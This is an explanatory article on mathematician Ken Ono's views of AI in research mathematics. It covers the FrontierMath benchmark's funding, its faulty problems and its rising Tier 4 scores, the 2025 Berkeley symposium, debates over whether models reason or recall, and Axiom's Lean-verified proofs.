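# Ken Ono on how well AI reasons in research mathematics

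## Ken Ono, FrontierMath and Axiom Math

Ken Ono is an American number theorist and a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave since December 2025. In 2025 he became one of the most widely quoted people on what AI can do in research mathematics. He had worked on FrontierMath, a test of AI on advanced mathematics, and had watched a model solve a problem of his own. He now works for Axiom Math, a startup whose AI writes proofs that a computer can check. His views on AI concern whether a model that gets a hard problem right has reasoned or merely retrieved the answer, how far a convincing argument is from a proof, and what remains for mathematicians to do once machines can answer their questions.

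Much of Ono's mathematics builds on the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician who died in 1920. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, so 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Ramanujan noticed that when a number ends in 4 or 9, its count of partitions is always a multiple of 5, and he found similar patterns for 7 and 11. In 2000 Ono proved in the *Annals of Mathematics* that patterns of this general kind exist for every prime number from 5 upwards. The main tool in such work is the modular form, a function with so much symmetry that a few of its coefficients determine all the others. Number theorists encode a sequence, such as the partition counts, in these coefficients and use the symmetry to prove facts about the sequence.

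Ono also told Physics Today in its *Q&A* (2026) that he was a main author on the paper that proved the umbral moonshine conjecture. "Moonshine" is mathematicians' term for unexpected matches between the coefficients of modular forms and the symmetry groups of apparently unrelated objects. The umbral version concerns 23 groups and the "mock" modular forms that grew out of Ramanujan's last letter. Ono's curriculum vitae lists more than 240 papers and 34 doctoral students. After a doctorate at UCLA in 1993 and a few years at Penn State, he held professorships at Wisconsin (1999–2011), Emory (2010–2020) and, from 2019, Virginia, where he chaired the mathematics department and then advised the provost on science and engineering. He was a vice president of the American Mathematical Society from 2018 to 2021. He therefore judges models' work in number theory as one of the field's leading experts.

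### Reasoning models and FrontierMath

An ordinary language model, such as those behind the first versions of ChatGPT, starts its answer at once and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. It may try a simpler case, abandon an approach, or recheck a calculation. Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good scores more likely. The model Ono encountered in Berkeley, OpenAI's o4-mini, was a reasoning model released in April 2025. It could also search the literature and run mathematical software, according to the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025). People there were therefore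 impressed by a model with tools, and it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the tools.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 70 mathematicians collaborated on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. The problems had to be new and unpublished because a model may otherwise reproduce a published solution from its training data. Each problem has one answer that a program can check. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. The model scores one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

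This makes grading easy and objective, but it also limits what a score means, because no one marks the argument. A model that spots a pattern, relies on it without proof and computes the right number gets the same point as one that could prove every step. Epoch tries to prevent lucky guesses by requiring "guessproof" answers, which a solver is unlikely to reach without doing the mathematics. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that it is still "not obvious" how far such tests measure reasoning, since memorised facts, pattern-matching and shortcuts can all lead to a correct answer. The format also excludes proof problems, a large part of what mathematicians work on, because they have no numerical answer.

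The original problems came in four tiers. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes the first three as covering undergraduate, graduate and research-level challenges. Tier 4 was meant to be harder still. Epoch, as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), called the Tier 4 problems "short-term research projects by professors and postdocs" and thought AI might fail to solve some of them for decades. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, so Tier 4 scores from that period are usually out of 48.

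The problems were less reliable than their authors' standing would suggest. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Any Tier 4 score from before that date rests partly on faulty problems. Even specialists writing at the edge of their own fields make mistakes, and other specialists can miss them for a year.

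### Who paid for the test

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and the way this came out damaged trust in the test early on. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. It asked before the November 2024 launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model, which had scored a little over 25% on the test.

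Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. After an Epoch contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI conceded, however, that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that some AI company was paying.

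OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but they can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems the company has seen. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a 2026 OpenAI model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that the company had and 55% of those it did not have. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems the company had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With samples this small, the comparison could miss a modest advantage from having the problems, though a large one on Tier 4 looks unlikely.

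### The Berkeley symposium

Ono's views on AI became widely known through a meeting held to finish the Tier 4 problem set. About 30 mathematicians gathered at Epoch's offices in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, a public web page, gave the date, the city and the names of the judges, but Epoch kept the problems secret. Press accounts emphasized the secrecy. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, told the Financial Times that he had needed a security card to visit the toilet. Lunch and dinner were brought in. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed problems only over the encrypted messaging app Signal, out of concern that ordinary email might end up in a model's training data.

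Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tested command of a particular technique from their own research. Participants were then to work with colleagues in the closest fields to make the problem harder, until current models could not solve it. Scientific American reports that the 30 participants worked in groups of six, and that a problem o4-mini failed to solve earned its author $7,500. Epoch had paid up to $1,000 a problem for the first three tiers. According to the Financial Times, Ono flew home with $1,500 for a problem that the model could not solve. Perhaps co-authors shared the $7,500, but neither article explains the difference.

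These payments affect how we should read the reports from the weekend. The participants earned money when the model failed, and they could all see that it was failing less often than they wanted, so their surprise at its successes ran against their interest. However, the workshop was meant for writing problems and wasn't designed as an experiment. People changed a problem and tried again until the model failed. The group found ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, but that number means little without knowing how many attempts it took to find them.

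Ono was one of five judges. He covered number theory, Sergei Gukov topology, Paata Ivanisvili analysis, Igor Pak combinatorics and Ravi Vakil algebraic geometry. The judges assessed the problems in their fields, including those that contributors had written earlier in the Tier 4 project. They also gave an award for the best problem, based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI. During the weekend Ono also gave o4-mini a problem of his own, and its correct answer became the best-known story of the meeting.

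Epoch also paid Ono as a freelancer, work he lists among his employment from 2024 to 2026. OpenAI paid Epoch for the benchmark, Epoch paid Ono, and the model he described to reporters was OpenAI's. The funding was public by then, and Epoch AI acknowledged it on the symposium's pages. There is no report that Ono's fee depended on how the model did. But he was a contractor on the project, and readers may not have realised this when the press described him as "a mathematician at the University of Virginia".

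### Axiom Math and the leave from Virginia

Ono joined Axiom Math as its "founding mathematician" in December 2025. Carina Hong, his former student, had started the company that March. Hong studied mathematics and physics at MIT, won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research, went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship and gave up a place at Stanford to found Axiom. The company wants to build an "AI mathematician", a system that can work through known results, propose new conjectures and verify its own reasoning with formal proofs, written in a language that a computer can check line by line.

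Investors see a market beyond mathematics because AI now writes code faster than people can check it, and a system that can verify a proof might also verify a program. Harmonic, Math Inc and Google DeepMind are developing similar tools. The swimming news site SwimSwam, which followed the story because Ono had spent years analysing the strokes of Virginia's swimmers, reported in *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia* that Axiom had raised $64 million when he arrived. In March 2026 Axiom raised another $200 million at a valuation above $1.6 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026).

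Ono's job includes designing problems that require real mathematical understanding, setting the benchmarks for Axiom's system, and helping to steer the work, according to Khanh Linh (2026), in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*. He does not write the software, but he told Physics Today that he had written three internal papers for the engineers in a single week and that he helps them understand how mathematicians work.

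Ono took leave from the University of Virginia (UVA) for this job, so the many accounts that say he "left academia" are wrong, or at best premature. He announced the move on Facebook, writing that he and his wife were "taking leave from UVA" and that "This isn't a goodbye to UVA, just a new chapter." He planned to keep supervising research and students there remotely. In April 2026, Physics Today also described the move as a leave of absence. The phrase "left academia" goes back at least to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal headline, which illuminem's *The math legend who just left academia* reproduces, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* still used it in October 2026.

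The evidence for the end of 2026 is weaker, but it also suggests that this still holds. Ono lists his Virginia chair as a current position. In August 2026, the University of Virginia's *Ken Ono* page listed him as Marvin Rosenblum Professor of Mathematics, but the page may have been out of date, since it also listed him as adviser to the provost, a post he gave up in January. On 30 November, 凤凰网 wrote that he had temporarily left his professorship, relying on earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal. None of these accounts mentions a resignation or a return date. Ono is best described as a tenured professor on leave who works for a startup and has a university post to return to if it fails.

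Ono has shares in Axiom. When Physics Today published its interview with him on 29 April 2026, the article reported him as saying he had no equity in the company. The magazine corrected this on 1 May with an editor's note that Ono had "since clarified that he has shares", but it did not give the size of the holding. He also told the magazine that his salary is similar to what Virginia had paid him, so the shares are what could make him rich, and their value depends on whether people come to want what Axiom sells.

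This affects some of his statements more than others. When he described o4-mini in May and June 2025, he was working for Epoch, and his only known connection with Axiom was that he had taught its founder. Since December 2025, whenever he has argued that language models make mistakes and that mathematics needs machines to verify their output, he has also been making the case for his employer's product. The argument may well be right, but his endorsement supports it less than it would have a year earlier.

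## Did the model reason or recall?

A model can reach the correct answer to a hard mathematical problem by recall, by reasoning, or by something in between. Suppose the problem asks for the number of partitions of some special kind. If the answer follows at once from a formula in an old paper, the model only has to find the paper, which is recall. If no published method is enough, it has to reason its way to a new argument. The answer may also follow from two papers that nobody has yet put together, and then the model has to see that they fit. This can arguably be called both recall and reasoning, and a lot of published mathematics is of this kind.

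Terence Tao described a similar spectrum in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other end, it recombines known results in ways that can count as real research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies on this spectrum.

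### Ten minutes in Berkeley

By the Saturday evening of the Berkeley symposium, Ono was frustrated that o4-mini kept solving problems the group had written to defeat it. According to Scientific American, he then gave it a problem that "experts in my field would recognize as an open question in number theory" and that he considered a good one for a PhD student. The model spent about two minutes finding and working through the related literature, then wrote that it would try a simpler "toy" version first, in order to learn. A few minutes later it wrote that it was ready for the full problem, and five minutes after that it gave a solution, which the magazine describes as correct. The solution ended with "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!"

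Early on Sunday, Ono alerted the other participants over Signal. He told Scientific American that he had never seen that kind of reasoning in a model. "That's what a scientist does," he said. "That's frightening." He also said that language models were "in some ways" already outperforming most of the best graduate students in the world. According to the article, Ono said colleagues had described the models as "approaching mathematical genius."

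Ono was reacting to how the model worked as well as to its answer. Starting with a toy version of the problem is some evidence against pure recall, since a model that had found the answer in a paper would not have needed to do so. But reinforcement learning also encourages this sort of habit in reasoning models, and the steps a model writes down may not faithfully record how it got its answer. Ono was also comparing o4-mini with a low baseline. He told Physics Today that earlier versions of ChatGPT would say 9.11 was larger than 9.8.

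### Ono's other accounts

Ono was more reserved in Epoch AI's interview *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, filmed at the symposium. He said the group had been working for only five or six hours, so the interview probably took place before his Saturday-night problem. He said that AI struggles with "the creative bits", the leaps beyond what is already in the literature. He thought its strength was knowledge, and doubted that he could ask a question it would fail to place in the right area of mathematics. He had also read transcripts of the models' work, where he found pages of apt references and places where a model caught a mistake and redid the calculation. He said he felt as if he were talking to a graduate student. Further on, he found scraps of Chinese and French among the formulas, which he took as a sign that the model was searching the literature for something it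 had recognised.

Eleven months later he told Physics Today that o4-mini might not get a research-level problem right, "but it said the right things and it knew the right papers". He said conversations with a beginning graduate student would take three or four months, or perhaps a year, to reach that level. He called language models "the most awesome librarians" and "stochastic parrots", critics' term for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. The experience depressed him for much of that summer, because the model seemed to have read everything he had written. He took some comfort in the last 3–5% of the effort behind a theorem, where a mathematician has to find an elegant new argument or carry out a difficult calculation that a model can't look up.

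These accounts mostly fit together if we take "in some ways" seriously. A model can know the literature better than a graduate student and apply standard methods faster, yet still be poor at finding a new idea. Ono had also begun to doubt that the two abilities are so different. In the Epoch AI interview, he wondered whether some of his own discoveries had been connections that formed after months of immersion, which would mean he had been doing "what the neural networks are doing, but just biologically". If so, a model that is very good at retrieving known results is already doing part of a scientist's job.

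Some of the conflict remains, because a parrot does not do "what a scientist does". Ono also lowered his comparison, from most of the best graduate students in 2025 to a beginning graduate student in 2026, although both remarks were about what he had seen in May 2025. His memory may also have simplified events. He told Physics Today that before the symposium he had been "very skeptical" that AI could be useful for research in mathematics, but at the symposium he told Epoch AI that he already used it in his research, to fill gaps in his reading and increasingly as a tool for discovery. His stake in Axiom is another reason to treat the 2025 statements as the better evidence of what he saw.

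### What the episode leaves open

Calling the problem "open" is odd, because the word normally means that nobody has solved it, and participants were supposed to write problems they could solve themselves. Asok (2025) writes in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that problems needing heavy computation even had to come with scripts that find the answer in under an hour. If Ono knew the answer, the problem was not open in the usual sense, and if he didn't, it is unclear how he could tell so quickly that the model was right. Perhaps he had an unpublished result, or could test the number by computer without having a proof. Whether he had already solved the problem matters because a problem its author has solved is more likely to yield to known methods.

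A correct number also doesn't show that the model had a proof. Aravind Asok, a mathematician who wrote about the symposium with input from five colleagues, reports that participants who read a model's working sometimes found it had solved a much simpler, related problem with the same answer. Asok compares this to an exam answer that is right for the wrong reason and would get a failing grade. The same weakness showed up when the website MathArena tested models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that five models, including o4-mini on its high setting, failed to produce a single completely correct solution.

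One success is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about reports of AI solving open problems, which applies here too: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In April 2025 o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, according to Scientific American. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that it scored 6.3% on Tier 4 that July, which is three problems out of 48. The Tier 4 score probably understates its ability, because problem writers earned their reward for problems that o4-mini had failed to solve. Still, neither figure suggests that o4-mini could usually do what Ono watched it do.

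Asok's account is the most detailed criticism of the press coverage from inside the meeting, and Ravi Vakil, one of Ono's fellow judges, was among its contributors. Asok denies that the meeting was secret in any dramatic sense and thinks the press exaggerated when it suggested that models were "faster" or "better" than professional mathematicians. He describes an echo effect in which stories of solved problems travelled from group to group. Asok writes that every participant received a $1,500 stipend, which is probably the $1,500 that Yang-Hui He, not Ono, flew home with, according to the Financial Times.

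Participants' observations varied by field. In combinatorics, Asok writes, models applied standard methods well but got stuck on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even when someone supplied the relevant papers or the correct first steps. In geometry and topology, they could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. In algebraic geometry, the response could change when someone restated a problem in terms of rings instead of shapes. Geometers move between the two fairly easily, so this sensitivity to wording looks more like keyword search than understanding the problem.

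Ono told the Financial Times that he was most impressed by the detailed searches, which turned up obscure but critical papers. Asok also found the models good at producing useful lists of references. Ono did not address Asok's criticisms in the Physics Today interview, but his description of the model there is much closer to Asok's than his June 2025 remarks were.

### Tier 4 scores and the 2026 audit

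Ono also forecast how long the Tier 4 problems would withstand AI. He told Epoch AI that he hoped the score would be zero "for quite some time", but doubted very much that it would still be zero by 2030. The table gives the scores since then. The January 2026 figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the June figures from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Where a source gives only a percentage, the count is the number of problems that matches it.

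| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | original | Wolf |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | original | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | original | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | original | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | corrected | The Decoder |
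| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | corrected | OpenAI |

Ono's hope failed within two months. His doubt about 2030 was justified, but it was a weak forecast because a single solved problem would have confirmed it. The Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that some model had solved each problem in at least one run. OpenAI had access to many of the problems, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 88%.

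The jump between early 2026 and June is partly due to corrections to the problems. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians reviewed. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure had risen to 42%.

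A model can lose points for a correct answer when the problem is faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly answered one public sample problem as written, but the problem itself contained an error. Since 19 of the original Tier 4 problems were corrected or removed, only about 30 of the 48 used for the older scores were sound. If all 18 of GPT-5.4 Pro's correct answers came from those, it solved about 60% of the sound problems, compared with 38% of all 48.

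Epoch also changed the test conditions. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. The older scores therefore can't be compared precisely with one another, let alone with the new ones. But the effect of these changes is too small to explain the rise from o4-mini's three problems to Astra's forty, so most of it must be real.

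### How later models found their answers

We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models reasoned, but the problems' authors have examined some of the solutions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 solved a Tier 4 problem written by Ono, who reviewed the solution generally favourably but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another author thought that models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

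GPT-5.4 Pro provided the clearest case of recall. It solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, according to Epoch AI. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. This is a good example of what Ono's librarian can do, and few mathematicians would be ashamed of solving a problem that way. The last Tier 4 problem that a model solved was also Pantone's, but he told 量子位 that this time the model's solution was quite close to his own.

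Unsolved problems make a better test because a model has no existing solution to copy. On 20 May 2026, three weeks after Physics Today published Ono's remark about librarians, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about points in the plane. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000.

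Success rates depend heavily on the choice of problems and on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of the ten research-level questions in First Proof right. So models of 2026 can produce arguments that are not in the literature, although they usually fail on the hardest problems. "Librarian" therefore understates what they can do, though it may have been a fair description of o4-mini.

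### Unpredictable transcripts and the need for guardrails

One of Ono's broader worries about AI came from reading the transcripts. He told Epoch AI that a model can give five completely different responses to the same question asked five times. Five years earlier, he would have said that a program with a fixed input always carries out the same steps. When that stops being true and you don't know why, he said, "then we should be worried".

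One well-understood reason attempts at the same problem differ is that the software usually picks each next word partly at random from those the model rates as likely, and one early choice can change the rest of the attempt. It is much harder to explain why one attempt finds the key idea and another misses it. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 in a single attempt, but 46% at least once in 32 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. o4-mini might have failed if Ono had given it his Saturday-night problem a second time.

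His other concerns were broader. Ono told Epoch AI that members of a US National Security Agency advisory board he sat on were "really worried" about misinformation and about losing control of basic infrastructure. He was also deeply worried about what AI would do to universities. Yet he called himself an optimist, because industries that the personal computer should have killed had reinvented themselves and become more productive.

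Ono thought it would be naive to push ahead at full speed without guardrails. The interviewer asked him to rate his outlook on AI progress from zero (erase the idea of intelligent machines) to ten (accelerate as quickly as possible). Ono ruled out one and ten and settled on "maybe seven". His condition was that policymakers give ample support and a real say to organisations working on AI safety, such as Constellation, the research institute where Epoch filmed the interview.

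## Convincing proofs and verified proofs

A language model can write a wrong proof that looks correct. After the Berkeley symposium, Yang-Hui He told Scientific American that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", which he listed alongside proof by induction and proof by contradiction. "If you say something with enough authority, people just get scared," he said. According to the article, Ono also worried that people might trust the model's results too much.

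Experts used to have some protection against convincing but wrong proofs, because people who were bad at mathematics usually wrote about it badly too. Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that they would emphasize the wrong things, and a reader could notice. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. A referee may now face an argument that looks professional throughout, with no hint of where the mistake might be.

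Ono trains his students to distrust smooth arguments. He told Epoch AI that in his introductory course on proofs at Virginia, he spends one class deliberately talking nonsense and has students find and fix all his mistakes for homework. One example begins with a true result. Let S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. Doubling every term gives 2S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2 + S, so S = 2. Ono then applies the same argument to a sum that grows without limit. The powers of 2 show the problem. If S = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, then 2S = 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is S − 1, so S = −1, which is impossible because every term is positive.

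Both arguments assume that S is a number. The running totals of the first series (1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ...) approach 2, but those of the second (1, 3, 7, 15, ...) grow without limit. Ono calls even the first argument a false proof, because it reaches the right answer without showing that the sum exists.

### What Lean checks

Ono's remedy is formal verification. He told Physics Today that Axiom is building tools for formalization, which means translating an informal proof into Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Ono likes to think of Lean as "the math teacher", and using it would expose the error in his classroom trick. Before separating the first term of an infinite sum from the rest, a Lean user has to prove that the sum converges, which is possible for the first series but not the second.

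Lean's kernel, a small program, makes the final check of a finished proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions and results already proved. An AI can guess and Lean's automation can have bugs, but the kernel still checks every step they produce. The kernel is fallible too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", the kind that can let a false statement through. Xena is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Lean's leading advocates.

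The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns the value 0 to every infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge. This convention is convenient for programmers, but it means that Lean will accept a proof that 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 0. A reader who doesn't know the convention will misunderstand that equation.

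Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. He writes it in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by requiring a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem now covers no cases, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The file would compile and have no gaps, and someone might well have named it "Fermat's Last Theorem".

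A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code among the results OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

### How AxiomProver works

AxiomProver is Axiom's system for finding and formalizing proofs. In the simplest case, it receives one file with a problem in ordinary mathematical language and another with a single line naming the version of Lean to use. It returns problem.lean, which contains its translation of the problem, and solution.lean, which contains the proof.

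The next step is to check for loopholes. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Axiom therefore checks that the main theorem doesn't depend on any "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also checks that solution.lean proves the statement in problem.lean and not an easier one. The company runs these checks with its own verifier, AXLE, but it has published the files, so anyone can repeat the checks.

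AxiomProver writes both the formal statement and the proof, so a person still has to check that problem.lean matches the original question. People then write the paper without using AI. They have to work out the ideas behind the code before they can explain them, because a Lean file spells out routine steps that a mathematician would skip and often follows whichever route suits Lean's library.

### Three papers

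The division of labour is clearest in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), which Dawei Chen of Boston College wrote with Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Ono and Jujian Zhang, all of Axiom. A k-differential gives a surface a geometry that is flat except at some cone-shaped points, whose angles are multiples of 360°/k. Geometers sort k-differentials into families, and an even-or-odd label called spin parity helps to tell the families apart. In 2022 Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron worked out the label for the two simplest kinds of surface, but their result depended on a conjecture in number theory that they couldn't prove. Dawei Chen brought the conjecture to Ono at a conference in early 2026.

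The conjecture concerns an odd number k of at least 3 and a number n chosen so that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Let m = (k − 1)/2, and let N be the number of pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ between 1 and m for which b₁ + b₂ is greater than m and b₂ has the same remainder as n × b₁ on division by k. The conjecture is that N is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd. For k = 7 the rounded number is 2, so N should always be even. With n = 1 there are two pairs, (2, 2) and (3, 3), and with n = 2 there are none.

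The proof has two steps, and both use a sum F(a), which is found by rounding (ai + m)/k down for each i from 1 to m and adding the results.

1. N = F(n + 1) − F(n). In the example with k = 7 and n = 1, F(2) is 2 and F(1) is 0, so N is 2.
2. F(a) is even when a is odd. When a is even, F(a) is odd or even according to whether (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd or even.

One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other even, so the two steps together prove the conjecture. The second step relies on Jacobi symbols, a classical tool that assigns +1 or −1 to certain pairs of numbers.

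AxiomProver received only the conjecture, with no geometric background and no hint about method. It produced the idea of using Jacobi symbols and the reduction to F, which, according to Chen and colleagues, nobody had noticed before. Dawei Chen and Gendron supplied the conjecture and the geometry that made it worth proving. The authors then asked the system to formalize the first step, Lemma 2.5, and Lean verified only that lemma. The second step, Lemma 2.4, rests on textbook results that the authors decided not to formalize, and the geometry is also outside the Lean proof. The appendix describes Lemma 2.5 as equivalent to the "number-theoretic content" of the conjecture. This overstates the lemma, because nothing about odd and even follows from it without the second step.

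Lean therefore added little certainty here, and AxiomProver's main contribution was the idea. The paper proves the verified lemma in about a page, which a number theorist could check quickly, and confidence in the full conjecture still depends on people reading the other step.

The formal proof covers more in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 21 people at Axiom, including Ono as one of five mathematical contributors. The paper concerns the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear throughout number theory. A prime p is regular if it doesn't divide the numerator of any of B₂, B₄, … up to B₍p₋₃₎. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents that are regular primes. Mathematicians expect about 39% of primes to be irregular, but the paper proves that almost every prime p divides none of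 the numerators in a shorter initial range, with indices up to slightly less than √p. For example, 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₁₂, but it passes the shorter test, which stops at B₁₀ for this prime.

The argument multiplies all the numerators in the range and shows that the product is too small to have many different prime factors. AxiomProver proved this theorem from a plain-language statement without human help, and Lean verified the whole proof. The proof takes about 3,500 lines, and more than 1,000 of them prove part of a classical theorem that the human version only cites. The paper's corollaries on deeper questions in number theory rely on published theorems that the system wasn't asked to prove.

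People gave AxiomProver much more input for *abc implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (Angdinata, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Ono co-wrote. The tau function is a sequence of whole numbers that Ramanujan studied. The paper shows that if the *abc* conjecture is true, almost no primes occur in the sequence, even ignoring minus signs. That conjecture, which was unproved when the paper appeared, limits how far repeated prime factors can dominate an equation a + b = c. AxiomProver received the main theorem, two lemmas that set out the strategy, and the source files of three earlier papers. It could also assume the *abc* conjecture and a result by the mathematician Boyan Xiong. Lean verified that the theorem follows from these assumptions, so if one of them is false, the theorem may be too.

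Xiong read the first draft and pointed out that a stronger form of his own result was available. The draft gave an upper bound of roughly X to the power 9/10 on the number of such primes up to X, and his comment brought the exponent down to 13/22. Lean can confirm that a bound is correct, but someone who knew the subject had to point out that a better one was possible.

Few outside assessments of how hard or important these three results are seem to have been published. Chen and colleagues call the methods in the paper on primes "standard for domain experts", which suggests that a specialist could have found the proof. There is better evidence that the parity conjecture was difficult, since two mathematicians who wanted the answer had been unable to find it. But they were working in geometry, and an interested number theorist might have found the short proof quickly.

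### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's largest formalization is much larger than the others and concerns the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: those of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which is the Monster. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

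On 26 October 2026, Axiom announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list Ono among the eight mathematical contributors but not among the four core contributors.

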